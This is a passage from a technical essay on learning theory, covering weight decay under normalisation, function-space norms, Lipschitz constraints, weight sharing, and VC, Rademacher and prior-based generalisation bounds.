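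Van Laarhoven tested this on CIFAR-10 with a four-layer convolutional network. Combinations of learning rate and decay that gave the same effective rate had roughly the same test error. When van Laarhoven reset the weights to norm 1 after every step, the decay coefficient hardly mattered except at large values. *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* (2018) reports a similar result for a deeper network on CIFAR-100. Without decay, the weights grew enough to cut the effective learning rate by a factor of 10 over the first 50 passes through the data. Differences in the effective rate explained nearly all of the improvement in generalisation from decay.

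Later work has made the account more exact and less tidy. Amin, Chang and Khanna (2026), in *When Does Scale-Invariant Optimization Become Unstable?*, prove that under stochastic gradient descent with decay the effective step $\Phi$ follows

$$\Phi_{t+1} = \frac{B_t\,\Phi_t}{1+\Phi_t^2\|g_t\|^2},$$

where $g_t$ is the gradient measured at unit norm. At a constant learning rate, $B_t = 1/(1-\eta\lambda)^2$. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.0005$, decay raises the effective step by 0.01% per update, while the denominator lowers it. In a simplified linear model that they solve exactly, the point where the two effects cancel is unstable. Training there swings back and forth instead of settling at the equilibrium that van Laarhoven assumed.

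The penalty does act on a few parameters. A gain matters little if another normalised layer follows, because that layer cancels it too. Van Laarhoven concludes that decay in effect regularises only the gains of the last layer. Kunin and colleagues reach a related conclusion about training without a penalty. Once an idealised version of gradient descent has separated the classes, it favours a large margin relative to some norm of the parameters. In ResNet-18, that norm covers only the weights and biases of the last layer. The ranking of functions therefore depends on how the architecture parameterises them, even where the parameterisation doesn't change which functions the network can express.

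Transformers, the architecture behind language models, place the gain before the weight matrix. Wen and colleagues write such a layer as $W(\gamma \odot \text{norm}(h))$, where $h$ is the incoming signal and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Replacing $W$ by $cW$ and $\gamma$ by $\gamma/c$ leaves the output unchanged, so a free gain can make up for a fixed matrix norm. Their argument covers one matrix at a time, but in a standard attention layer the same gain comes before the three matrices that produce queries, keys and values. It can't make up for all three if their scales change by different amounts. Most of their models normalise the queries and keys separately, which removes part of this problem.

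Graldi, Orvieto and Koloskova (2026), in *From Learning Rates to Rotational Schedules*, note that standard transformers are not in general exactly scale invariant, but treating them as scale invariant is still useful. When they took the growth of the weights into account, they correctly predicted which of two learning-rate schedules would work better for a language model with 720 million weights. An earlier analysis based on the learning rate alone ranked the two schedules in the wrong order.

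### What the norm costs in regression

In regression, dividing the output by eight changes the prediction, so rescaling the whole network does not avoid a limit on the weights. But different weights can compute the same function. A single hidden unit with an incoming weight of 10 and an outgoing weight of 0.1 computes the same function as one with both weights equal to 1, although the squared norms are 100.01 and 2. Rannen Triki, Berman and Blaschko (2017), in *Function Norms and Regularization in Deep Networks*, conclude that the norm of the weights is not a measure of the function at all. They also prove that computing any true function norm from the weights of a ReLU network with four or more layers is NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist.

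For shallower networks, a different approach gives exact answers. We can define the cost of a function as the smallest norm among all the networks that compute it. Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019), in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, calculated this cost for a network with one input and one hidden layer of unlimited width:

$$h(x) = \sum_i a_i\,[w_i x + b_i]_+ + c,$$

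where $[\cdot]_+$ is the ReLU. They measure the weights by $\tfrac12\sum_i(a_i^2 + w_i^2)$ and leave the biases free.

Each unit bends the graph of the function once, at $x = -b_i/w_i$, and changes its slope there by $|a_i w_i|$. For a given product, $\tfrac12(a_i^2 + w_i^2)$ is smallest when the two weights are equal in size, and its value is then $|a_i w_i|$. At its cheapest, a unit therefore costs exactly as much as it bends the graph. Adding up the bends gives the total change in slope, or total curvature, which for a smooth function is the integral of $|f''|$. The full result is

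$$\text{cost}(f) = \max\left(\int |f''(x)|\,dx,\;\; |f'(-\infty) + f'(\infty)|\right).$$

The second term accounts for functions such as $f(x) = x$, which never bends but still needs nonzero weights. A network can represent it with two units, $[x]_+$ and $-[-x]_+$, and the second term is then 2.

A limit on this cost shrinks the class of functions a network can represent. Suppose sixteen points lie one unit apart, with heights that alternate between 0 and 1. Savarese and colleagues prove that no exact fit has a lower cost than joining the points with straight lines. The slope switches between 1 and $-1$ at fourteen points, so the cost is $14 \times 2 = 28$. A limit of 20, which corresponds to a weight norm of about 6.3, therefore rules out every curve through these points, however many hidden units the network has. If the heights were $-1$ and $1$ and only the sign mattered, the same zigzag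 would have a cost of 56, but dividing it by a thousand would reduce the cost to 0.056 without changing any label.

A penalty on the weights ranks functions but leaves many tied. Savarese and colleagues trained networks with 20 and 100 hidden units to pass through the same ten points, with the penalty weighted very lightly. Both reached the lowest possible penalty, 4.35, with visibly different curves, because a gradual bend and a sharp one have the same penalty if the slope changes by the same total. A network with one more hidden unit than there are data points can reach the minimum, so the result doesn't depend on infinite width.

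Ongie, Soudry and colleagues (2019), in *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets*, extended the calculation to $d$ inputs. For each direction in the input space, they integrate the function over every flat slice perpendicular to that direction, which gives a profile that depends only on the slice's position. This is the Radon transform. If the function is smooth enough and $d$ is odd, the smallest sum of squared weights that can represent it is proportional to the integral of the absolute value of the profiles' $(d+1)$th derivatives over all positions and directions. Their network also has one linear term whose weights are not counted in the sum. With one input, each slice is a single point, so the profile is the function itself and the formula reduces to the integral of $|f''|$.

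With more inputs, a function must therefore be smoother for a network to represent it with a finite weight norm. A rounded bump, equal to $(1-\|x\|^2)^2$ inside the unit ball and zero outside, needs a norm of about 46 with three inputs. Shrinking it to a tenth of its radius at the same height multiplies the required norm by ten. With five inputs, no finite norm is enough even for the original bump.

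A pyramid on the plane, with height $1-|x|-|y|$ where that is positive and zero elsewhere, also requires an infinite norm in a network with one hidden layer. Such a network can approximate the pyramid, but the norm it needs grows without limit as the approximation improves. A penalty on the norm therefore excludes the exact pyramid for any positive coefficient, even though it seems only to favour simpler functions. A network with two hidden layers can represent the pyramid exactly with a finite norm: four units in the first layer compute $|x| + |y|$, and one in the second subtracts this from 1 and sets negative values to zero. The restriction again does not apply to classification, even with one hidden layer, because a smooth function with a finite norm can be positive inside the pyramid's diamond-shaped base and negative outside it.

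### Limits on how fast the output can change

Instead of the weights, a designer can limit how sensitive the output is to the input. A function is $L$-Lipschitz if

$$\|f(x)-f(z)\| \le L\,\|x-z\|$$

for all inputs $x$ and $z$. The main use is protection against adversarial examples, inputs with tiny changes that someone has chosen to fool the network. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, explain how the limit produces a guarantee. If the winning score leads the runner-up by a margin $m$, no change to the input shorter than $m/(\sqrt{2}L)$ can alter the verdict. With $L = 1$ and a margin of 0.7, that distance is about 0.5.

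A plain layered network's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of its layers' spectral norms. Muon with weight decay limits each matrix's spectral norm to $1/\lambda$, so it also limits the network's Lipschitz constant. This may not restrict the network much, since twelve layers with a limit of 10 each allow a constant of up to $10^{12}$.

A Lipschitz limit of 1 rules out some regression functions, such as $f(x) = 2x$. *Pay attention to your loss* (Béthune, Boissin and colleagues, 2021) argues that the limit is not a handicap in classification, although researchers had long thought it was. The argument again depends on scale. An ordinary feed-forward network has some finite Lipschitz constant $L$, even if its value is unknown. Dividing the network's outputs by $L$ gives a 1-Lipschitz network with the same decision boundaries. The new network is no more robust than the original, because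 the division shrinks the margin and the Lipschitz constant by the same factor.

The boundary between classes can be arbitrarily intricate. For two classes, the distance from a point to the boundary, counted as positive on one side and negative on the other, is a 1-Lipschitz function, meaning that it never changes faster than its input. Its sign reproduces the classifier exactly. Béthune and colleagues trained a 1-Lipschitz network to reproduce this distance function for the outline of a fractal snowflake. They also trained one to fit random labels on 99.96% of the images in CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes.

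Béthune and colleagues attribute much of the poor reputation of 1-Lipschitz networks to the loss. Suppose two points with opposite labels lie 0.2 apart. A 1-Lipschitz function that treats them evenly can give them scores of at most 0.1 and $-0.1$. Cross-entropy turns a score of 0.1 into a probability of 52%, so both points have a high loss even though the network classifies them correctly. Training may then produce a network that misclassifies such pairs in exchange for larger margins elsewhere. Multiplying every score by 100 in the loss raises the probability to 99.995%. This multiplier, which they call the temperature, has the same effect on training as raising $L$. After tuning the loss, they reached 88.2% accuracy on held-out CIFAR-10 images with a small 1-Lipschitz network.

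A 1-Lipschitz classifier has finite capacity on a bounded set of inputs if it must abstain whenever its score is below a positive threshold, called the margin, but infinite capacity if the threshold is zero. A limit on the slope therefore restricts classifiers only when the scale of the output is also fixed.

In practice, the gap has closed slowly. *LipNeXt* (2026) notes that Lipschitz networks often underfit even small data sets such as CIFAR-100, and that the gains from larger models used to level off quickly. Its design, which avoids attention, kept improving up to a billion weights. This is easier to explain by difficulties in training than by a shortage of classifiers the networks can represent.

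Standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant over unbounded inputs, so Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, changed the transformer architecture to obtain one. They rescaled the attention scores, replaced each residual sum with a weighted average, and removed the normalisation layers. They also capped the norms of the weight matrices after every training step. On internet text, a model with 145 million weights and a bound of 10 predicted 21.2% of next tokens (words or parts of words) correctly, compared with 39.4% for an unconstrained baseline. To match the baseline, they had to loosen the bound to $10^{264}$ and train on four times as much text.

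The bound is probably very loose, so it does not show that good language models need enormous Lipschitz constants. It multiplies worst cases over all the layers, whereas the largest internal signal that Newhouse and colleagues saw in a batch of 393,000 tokens was 160, compared with 148,480 in the baseline. In exact arithmetic, dividing the final scores by $10^{263}$ would also turn the accurate model into one with a bound of 10 and the same top guess for every token, although its probabilities would be useless because all tokens would be almost equally likely. The fall to 21.2% therefore reflects tight caps on every matrix in a residual architecture, at the output scale used in training. It does not show that a bound of 10 on the whole network excludes accurate predictors.

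### Sharing weights

Rescaling can undo a limit on the size of weights, but not a rule that certain weights must be equal, because equal weights stay equal when we multiply them by the same number. Convolution imposes such a rule, and it also sets all the weights outside a small window to zero. A fully connected layer that maps a 32 × 32 grid of pixels to another grid of that size has 1,048,576 weights, while a convolutional layer with a 3 × 3 window has nine. The convolutional layer can detect vertical edges everywhere in the picture, but not vertical edges in the top half and horizontal ones in the bottom half.

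Whether the whole network can represent fewer classifiers depends on the later layers. If the network averages the final signals over all positions, and the image wraps round at its borders, it gives the same output for an image and any shifted copy, so no choice of weights lets it distinguish a dog on the left from the same dog on the right. If a fully connected layer comes last, the network can use position, although the shared weights still restrict what reaches that layer.

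LeCun and colleagues used this hard form of sharing in 1989 to read handwritten digits from US postal codes. Their network had 64,660 connections but only 9,760 independent parameters. They decided in advance which connections had to share a weight, because they knew that a stroke detector useful in one part of the image would be useful in another.

Nowlan and Hinton proposed a soft version in 1992, in *Simplifying Neural Networks by Soft Weight-Sharing*. They add the penalty

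$$-\sum_i \ln \sum_j \pi_j\,\mathcal{N}(w_i;\,\mu_j, s_j^2),$$

which treats each weight $w_i$ as a draw from a mixture of bell curves with centres $\mu_j$, widths $s_j$ and proportions $\pi_j$. Weights close to a centre are cheap, so they tend to form clusters of nearly equal values. Training adjusts the curves along with the weights. With one curve centred on 0.5 and a width of 0.1, a weight of 0.8 costs 4.5 more than a weight of 0.5. If the width shrinks to 0.01, the difference grows to 450, which is close to a hard rule, but strong enough evidence in the data can still outweigh it.

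LeCun's network has knowledge about images built in, whereas Nowlan and Hinton's penalty favours clusters of weights without specifying which weights belong together, so it does not by itself favour translation equivariance. Wilson's softened convolution lies between the two, since it specifies which weights should be equal but only penalises differences between them.

The table below assumes a network of fixed, finite size unless noted otherwise. It lists dropout and early stopping with the penalties because they change how training sets the weights but don't limit their final values.

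| Regulariser | Fewer real-valued functions? | Fewer classifiers? |
|---|---|---|
| Norm penalty with a finite coefficient | No | No |
| Norm penalty, one hidden layer of unlimited width, several inputs | Yes, those of infinite cost | No, apart from points on the boundary |
| Norm limit, plain ReLU network | Yes | No |
| Norm limit, ReLU network with residual connections and no normalisation | Yes | Yes, if the limit is tight |
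| Norm limit on weights whose scale a normalisation layer cancels | No | No |
| Lipschitz limit on the whole network, output scale free | Yes | No |
| Lipschitz limit with a required margin | Yes | Yes |
| Convolution with averaging over all positions | Yes | Yes |
| Soft weight sharing | No | No |
| Dropout, early stopping | No | No |

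## Generalisation bounds that depend on the size of the function class

Weight sharing removes functions that a network could otherwise represent. In 1989, LeCun and colleagues justified this restriction by arguing that a network with fewer free parameters has a lower VC dimension, a measure of the size of a function class, and is therefore more likely to generalise correctly (quoted in Sterkenburg's *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, 2025). The theory they relied on provides the strongest case for restriction because it bounds the generalisation gap of every function in a class at once, and the bound tightens as the class shrinks.

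### From one function to a whole class

If a single classifier is chosen before anyone looks at the data and is then tested on $m$ random examples, its error rate on the sample approaches its true error rate as $m$ grows. By Hoeffding's inequality, the two differ by at most $\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/2m}$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. For 10,000 examples and $\delta = 0.05$, this bound is 1.4 percentage points.

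Training chooses the function after looking at the data, so this guarantee doesn't cover it. In a large class some functions fit the sample by luck, and training seeks out functions that fit. The remedy is to ask for a sample that represents every function in the class $\mathcal{H}$ at the same time:

$$\Pr\big[\,|L_D(h) - L_S(h)| \le \epsilon \;\text{ for all } h \in \mathcal{H}\,\big] \ge 1-\delta,$$

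where $L_S(h)$ is the error rate on the sample and $L_D(h)$ the true error rate. A class has the uniform convergence property if, for every $\epsilon$ and $\delta$, some sample size achieves this whatever distribution the data come from.

With $N$ functions in the class, we can allow each of them a failure probability of $\delta/N$, so that the chance of any failure is at most $\delta$. Hoeffding's inequality then gives

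$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln N + \ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

With the same 10,000 examples, the bound rises from 1.4 to 3.0 points for a class of a million functions, and to 34 points for a class of $10^{1000}$. For $10^{10000}$ functions it exceeds 100 points, which makes it useless.

Uniform convergence also justifies choosing the function with the lowest training error. Call that function $\hat h$ and the best function in the class $h^*$. Then

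$$L_D(\hat h) \le L_S(\hat h) + \epsilon \le L_S(h^*) + \epsilon \le L_D(h^*) + 2\epsilon.$$

The first and last steps use uniform convergence, and the middle one holds because $\hat h$ has the lowest training error. The result bounds the estimation error but not the approximation error, which may be large if the class is small.

### Measuring a class by the labels it can fit

Most classes contain infinitely many functions, so counting them doesn't work. Vapnik and Chervonenkis instead counted the labellings that a class can produce on a finite set of inputs. A class shatters a set of inputs if its functions can produce every possible assignment of two labels to those inputs. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. Straight lines in the plane shatter three points at the corners of a triangle. They cannot shatter any four points (on a square, for instance,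 no line separates one diagonal pair from the other), so their VC dimension is 3.

The central theorem of the subject, for problems with two labels, is that a class has the uniform convergence property if and only if its VC dimension $d$ is finite. The same condition is necessary and sufficient for learnability, meaning that some method, given enough examples, will probably come close to the best function in the class under any distribution. The gap is at most

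$$\epsilon = c\,\sqrt{\frac{d + \ln(1/\delta)}{m}}$$

for some constant $c$. A class with a quarter of the VC dimension has a bound about half as large, or needs about a quarter of the examples for the same bound.

VC dimension need not match the number of parameters. The functions $\sin(\alpha x)$ have one parameter, but their VC dimension is infinite, because we can choose $\alpha$ to make the sign of the sine match any labels on any number of suitably placed points. VC dimension also doesn't depend on how complicated the individual functions look. A class of ten rapidly oscillating functions has a VC dimension of at most 3, because shattering four points requires sixteen functions.

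Rademacher complexity measures capacity on the inputs that actually occur. Give each of $m$ inputs a random sign $s_i$, $+1$ or $-1$, and ask how well the best function in the class matches the signs:

$$\mathcal{R} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\sup_{h\in\mathcal{H}} \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m s_i\,h(x_i)\right].$$

For classifiers with outputs of $\pm 1$, the Rademacher complexity $\mathcal{R}$ is 0 for a class containing one function and 1 for a class that can fit every labelling of the sample. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over samples of size $m$, the true error of every function in the class exceeds its training error by at most $\mathcal{R} + \sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/2m}$. If a network can fit random labels on its training inputs, $\mathcal{R}$ is close to 1 and the bound is uninformative, because the error can never exceed 1.

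For linear functions $w \cdot x$ with $\|w\| \le r$ and inputs no longer than $b$, the complexity takes two steps to work out. The best $w$ points along the sum of the signed inputs, so $\mathcal{R}$ is $r/m$ times the expected length of that sum. A sum of $m$ vectors with random signs has a typical length of at most $b\sqrt{m}$, which gives

$$\mathcal{R} \le \frac{r\,b}{\sqrt{m}}.$$

With $r = 10$, $b = 1$ and 10,000 examples, this is 0.1, whether the function has a hundred weights or a billion. A limit on the norm can therefore control capacity in a model with far more weights than examples.

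### Structural risk minimisation

Someone who doesn't know how large a function class to choose can use the bounds to favour smaller classes without ruling out larger ones. Vapnik and Chervonenkis called this method structural risk minimisation.

It starts with a sequence of classes $\mathcal{H}_1, \mathcal{H}_2, \dots$, usually each inside the next, such as polynomial boundaries of increasing degree. Each has a finite VC dimension $d_n$. We must fix the sequence before seeing the data. We then share out the permitted failure probability, giving class $n$ a portion $p_n\delta$, where the $p_n$ add up to at most 1. Every class now has its own bound,

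$$\epsilon_n = c\,\sqrt{\frac{d_n + \ln(1/p_n) + \ln(1/\delta)}{m}},$$

and with probability at least $1-\delta$ all the bounds hold together. Finally, we choose the function with the smallest value of

$$L_S(h) + \epsilon_{n(h)},$$

where $n(h)$ is the class with the smallest bound among those that contain $h$.

Sterkenburg's example has a hundred nested classes with VC dimensions from 1 to 100 and equal portions. With $c = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $m = 20{,}000$, the penalty is 2.1 percentage points for the first class, 4.0 for the 25th and 7.3 for the last. To be chosen, a function that appears only in the last class must beat one from the 25th by 3.3 points on the training data. The penalty shrinks as the data accumulate, as it did in Wilson's polynomial, and with a hundred times as much data a margin of 0.33 points is enough.

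Structural risk minimisation can return any polynomial boundary, even though the class of all such boundaries has infinite VC dimension. Sterkenburg and colleagues therefore classify it as a preference bias. But its penalties come from bounds on restricted classes, so the classical theory supports this preference because it supports restriction. The guarantee is also weaker than for a single small class, since the number of examples needed depends on which class contains the best function, which nobody knows in advance.

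Sterkenburg argues that such a preference is reasonable even without assuming that the truth is simple. In the example, minimising training error over the largest class gives a bound of 7.2 points. Structural risk minimisation lowers this to 4.0 if the best function lies in the 25th class, and raises it only to 7.3 if the best function lies in the last. Its bound is lower for 95 of the 100 classes. If the method selects a function from an early class and that function has high training error, the user can also infer from the bounds that its true error is probably high, and try something else.

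This justifies having some ordering of classes, but not any particular ordering. The theorems would still hold if an engineer put a few very complicated functions in the first class and the straight lines in the last. The guarantees are stronger when the early classes contain good functions, which depends on the problem. If a user tries a new ordering after seeing a poor result, that ordering depends on the data, so the original guarantee no longer applies unless fresh data are available. Sterkenburg does not claim that the argument extends to dropout or early stopping.

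### Norms and margins

VC bounds are far too loose for large networks. *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) gives a standard bound for ReLU networks that is proportional to depth times width divided by $\sqrt m$, where $m$ is the number of training examples. For a network with five layers of 1,024 units and 60,000 training images, this is about 21, ignoring constants, and any bound above 1 is uninformative.

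Weight decay suggests a different sequence of classes: balls of increasing radius in the space of weights. In a plain ReLU network, these balls all have the same VC dimension, because rescaling the layers can bring any classifier into any ball without changing the classes it predicts. Shrinking the weights does shrink the margin, which is the gap between the top two scores, so bounds that use this margin can differ between balls. Bartlett argued in 1998 that the size of a network's weights matters more for generalisation than their number, provided that the network classifies the training examples with a sufficient margin.

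*Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks* (Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro, 2015) shows that limiting the sum of the $p$th powers of all the weights controls capacity regardless of the network's width only if $p$ is at most 2, even at a fixed depth. Weight decay uses the squared norm, where $p = 2$, the largest value allowed. The box that Lion imposes is outside this range because it limits only the largest weight, so capacity still grows with width.

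As *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017) presents their result, the capacity of a network with $d$ layers is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\gamma^2}\prod_{k=1}^{d} 4\,\|W_k\|_F^2,$$

where $\gamma$ is the margin and $\|W_k\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared weights in layer $k$. Halving all the weights in a three-layer network divides both the product and $\gamma^2$ by 64, so the rescaling that defeated a plain norm limit has no effect here. The factor of 4 per layer is costly, however, and comes to 1,024 for five layers.

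Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, replaced these sums with spectral norms. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the error rate on new data is at most the fraction of training examples with a margin below $\gamma$, plus

$$\frac{b\; s_1 s_2 \cdots s_d}{\gamma\sqrt{m}}\;\Big[(t_1/s_1)^{2/3} + \dots + (t_d/s_d)^{2/3}\Big]^{3/2}.$$

Here $b$ is the length of the longest input, and $s_k$ is the spectral norm of layer $k$, the largest factor by which its matrix can stretch a vector. The product of the $s_k$ also bounds the network's Lipschitz constant. The number $t_k$ is the sum, over the units in layer $k$, of the distance each unit's weights have moved from their initial values. The last factor therefore measures how much training has changed the network relative to the size of its matrices. The number of weights does not appear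 outside the logarithms. A larger $\gamma$ reduces the second term, but more training examples then count as failures.

Training does not have to constrain these norms. The proof groups networks into classes by norm and applies uniform convergence to each class, much as in structural risk minimisation. The norm of the trained network's weights determines which class it belongs to.

Nagarajan and Kolter tested whether such bounds follow the behaviour of real networks. They trained networks with five layers of 1,024 units on different numbers $m$ of images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Each run used one example per step and continued until 99% of the training images had a margin of at least 10. Test error fell in proportion to $m^{-0.43}$, so ten times as much data cut it to 37% of its former value. But the product of the spectral norms grew roughly in proportion to $m$, and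 the bounds grew at least as fast as $m^{0.68}$, or almost fivefold for ten times the data. The bounds behaved better with larger batches. A bound that grows as the error falls cannot explain why more data helps, which is a more serious problem than a loose constant in a bound that shrinks at the right rate. Sterkenburg and colleagues concluded in 2026 that norm and margin bounds are still typically vacuous for networks that fit their training data exactly.

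### Exact fits to noisy labels

Label noise creates a more basic obstacle. Suppose that even the best possible classifier is wrong with probability $q$, because the labels are partly random. A network that fits all its training labels has $L_S(\hat h) = 0$, so its gap is

$$L_D(\hat h) - L_S(\hat h) = L_D(\hat h) \ge q.$$

If 10% of the labels are random errors of this kind, the gap is at least 10 percentage points however much data we collect. Sterkenburg and colleagues use this derivation to argue that bounds on the gap become vacuous when a model interpolates noisy data. The derivation certainly rules out explaining such a model by a fixed class of finite VC dimension, because the gap would then have to go to zero as the amount of data grows.

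"Vacuous" is too strong when $q$ is small, though. If $q$ is 10% and we could prove that the gap is at most 11 points, we would know that a network with no training errors has an error rate within a point of the best achievable. The derivation shows that a bound has to level off at $q$ instead of falling to zero, and it doesn't constrain the bound when the labels are clean.

### Good generalisation without uniform convergence

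Nagarajan and Kolter constructed a problem with clean labels in which uniform convergence still fails. Each input has a signal $x_1$ and a long noise vector $x_2$. In the simplest version the signal is one number, $2y/\sqrt{m}$, where $y = \pm 1$ is the label. The noise has $D$ coordinates, many more than there are examples, and each is an independent draw from a bell curve with variance $32/D$. A linear classifier starts with zero weights and takes one gradient step of size 1 for each example, so it ends with

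$$w_1 = 2\sqrt{m}, \qquad w_2 = \sum_i y_i\,x_2^{(i)}.$$

On a new example, the signal contributes $4y$ to the score. The example's noise is independent of the noise stored in $w_2$, so it contributes a random amount with standard deviation $32\sqrt{m/D}$. For $m = 1{,}000$ and $D = 1{,}000{,}000$, this is about 1, and the classifier errs on about 4 new examples in 100,000. On a training example, $w_2$ contains the example's own noise, which adds about $32y$. The score is then about $36y$, so the classifier gets all the training examples right.

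Now suppose we reverse the noise in every training example, turning $x_2$ into $-x_2$, and keep the signals and labels. The score becomes roughly $4y - 32y = -28y$, so the classifier gets every reversed example wrong. Yet the reversed sample is exactly as probable as the original, because the bell curve is symmetric about zero.

Uniform convergence lets us discard a small set of unlucky samples, but the set must be the same for all functions. Suppose we discard a quarter of all samples. Their mirror images make up at most another quarter, so for at least half of all samples, we keep both the sample and its mirror image. Almost any of these samples yields a classifier with a true error near 0 but an error of 100% on the mirror image. The uniform bound is therefore nearly 1. Shrinking the class doesn't help, since the argument already uses only classifiers that the algorithm returns, all of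 which have tiny true error.

They found the same pattern in a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units, trained to tell apart points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.1. Test error fell as the training set grew to about 65,000 examples. But when they moved every training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match, the network misclassified all of the moved points. They conjecture that large networks learn a boundary that is simple overall but has small distortions around the training data. These distortions hardly affect new examples but are enough to make a uniform bound too loose to be useful.

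The theorem concerns two-sided bounds, which limit how much worse a function can do on a sample than in general, as well as how much better. A one-sided bound would be easy to satisfy, because every classifier involved has a tiny true error, but the paper identifies no standard technique that gives a purely one-sided bound. It also states that uniform convergence may still work for training with explicit regularisation such as weight decay, so the construction doesn't show that capacity can't explain generalisation in regularised networks.

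### Uniform convergence for a substitute

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, reply that the theory can apply to a close relative of the learned function. For a substitute $Q$, they split the expected gap into three parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L_D(\hat h) - L_D(Q)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[L_D(Q) - L_S(Q)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[L_S(Q) - L_S(\hat h)\big].$$

Only the middle part needs uniform convergence. The other two measure how much the substitute differs from the learned function, one on new data and the other on the training data.

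One of their examples resembles Nagarajan and Kolter's. Inputs are strings of, say, 40 bits, and the label records whether at most half of them are ones. An artificial learner follows the correct rule except on strings made by flipping every bit of a training input. With 10,000 examples it errs on fewer than one new string in 100 million, but it gets all the flipped strings wrong, so uniform convergence fails. The substitute discards the first $k$ bits of each training input and averages the learner's answers over random replacements. This reduces the probability of getting a flipped string wrong to about $2^{-k}$. Discarding 20 bits gives a bound of 7% on the learner's expected gap, and discarding 30 gives 0.005%.

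In linear regression with more weights than examples, their substitute is the smallest-norm solution that fits the training data with the label noise removed. It converges uniformly under the same conditions on the inputs that Bartlett and colleagues required in an earlier analysis. Negrea and colleagues first claimed weaker conditions but later corrected an error. The third part of the gap tends to the noise variance, as it must for a model that fits noise exactly.

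This lets uniform convergence serve as part of an explanation, but a separate argument has to show that the substitute predicts about as well as the real model. Neither example gives a general method for finding a substitute for a trained deep network.

### Small norm among exact fits

Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, keep the learned function and narrow the comparison to functions that fit the training data exactly and have a small norm. Their setting is linear regression with squared error, Gaussian inputs and more weights than examples. With high probability, every exact fit whose weights have norm at most $r$ has a true error of at most about

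$$\frac{r^2\,T}{m},$$

where $T$ is the average squared length of an input, leaving out a few directions in which the inputs vary most. The radius has to be large enough for the ball to contain an exact fit. If the true weights are $w^*$ and the noise has variance $\sigma^2$, a norm of about $\|w^*\| + \sigma\sqrt{m/T}$ is enough, provided that the remaining variance is spread over far more directions than there are examples. Substituting this for $r$ gives

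$$\left(\sigma + \|w^*\|\sqrt{T/m}\right)^2.$$

For $\sigma^2 = 0.25$ and $\|w^*\| = 1$, the bound is 0.36 when $T/m = 0.01$ and 0.26 when $T/m = 0.0001$. As $T/m$ shrinks, the bound approaches the noise variance, which is the lowest error any predictor can achieve, so it fully answers the objection from noisy labels. Fitting the noise does little harm in this setting because the solution spreads it thinly over many directions that have little effect on predictions for new inputs.

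The result covers all exact fits with a low norm, not only the one with the smallest norm. A solution with a norm 10% above the minimum has a bound 21% higher. This makes it more credible that the norm itself explains the good predictions, rather than some other feature of the minimum-norm solution. But the proof depends on Gaussian inputs, and the model is linear.

This proof considers only functions inside the ball, though the model can still represent functions outside it. Training stays inside the ball because it favours exact fits with small norms. A bound that depends on class size can therefore explain why a soft preference works, if we can show that the preference reliably leads to functions in a small class.

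### When any bound can be tight

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) asked whether a better formula could work for all large models. They studied estimates of the true error that depend on the training set, the learned function and the function class. They proved that any such estimate must often be wrong by about an eighth or more if the class has VC dimension $d$ and the training set has at most $d/2$ examples.

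The reason is that a learner that has found the true function can look identical to one that has only fitted the sample. Suppose the class shatters 2,000 images, a function drawn at random from the class labels them, and a learner is trained on 1,000 of them. One learner happens to return the true function, so its error is 0. Another returns an arbitrary function that fits the sample and gets about half of the unseen images wrong, for a true error of at least about 25%. An estimate based only on the returned function and the sample cannot distinguish these two situations, so it is off by at least 12.5 points in one of them. In at least one of the two situations, the estimate is off by this much about half the time.

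Letting the error estimate depend on the training algorithm only partly helps. An algorithm may favour one family of functions and learn them well from few examples, but a sample that fits a function in the family can also come from one outside it, and the algorithm then returns the wrong function. For one class of rules with eleven possible labels, any two rules disagree on ten elevenths of the inputs. The algorithm's error is therefore either 0 or about 91%, and any estimate of it is off by about 45 percentage points with a probability of more than 0.4.

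These theorems average over data sets that include many arbitrary labellings, and Gastpar and colleagues acknowledge that people disagree about how far the results apply to published bounds. A bound can be tight for photographs and loose for random labels. A user can check a particular case with held-out data, but this measures the generalisation gap without explaining it. Gastpar and colleagues recommend stating which distributions or training algorithms a bound is for if it is meant to explain generalisation. The result for low-norm exact fits does this, since it assumes Gaussian inputs and a linear relationship. Nobody can write down the distribution of photographs or text in this way, so an explanation for such data has to specify in some other form which functions the data are likely to require.

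## Generalisation bounds that depend on a preference among functions

A prior specifies in advance which functions the data are likely to require by giving every function a weight. The class of functions can be any size, because the bound on the generalisation gap depends on the weight of the function that training returns and not on the size of the class. This is the main theoretical argument that a soft preference is enough.

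### A separate bound for each function

Suppose that we can list the functions in a class one after another, even if the list never ends. Any network that runs on a computer meets this condition, as Wilson points out, because its stored weights can take only finitely many values. Before seeing the data, we choose a prior $P$ whose weights add up to at most 1. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over samples of $m$ independent examples, every function $h$ in the class then satisfies

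$$L_D(h) \le L_S(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/P(h)) + \ln(1/\delta)}{2m}},$$

where $L_S$ and $L_D$ are the sample and true error rates, as before. This is the countable-hypothesis bound. For a loss that ranges over an interval of width $\Delta$ instead of 1, the square root is multiplied by $\Delta$.

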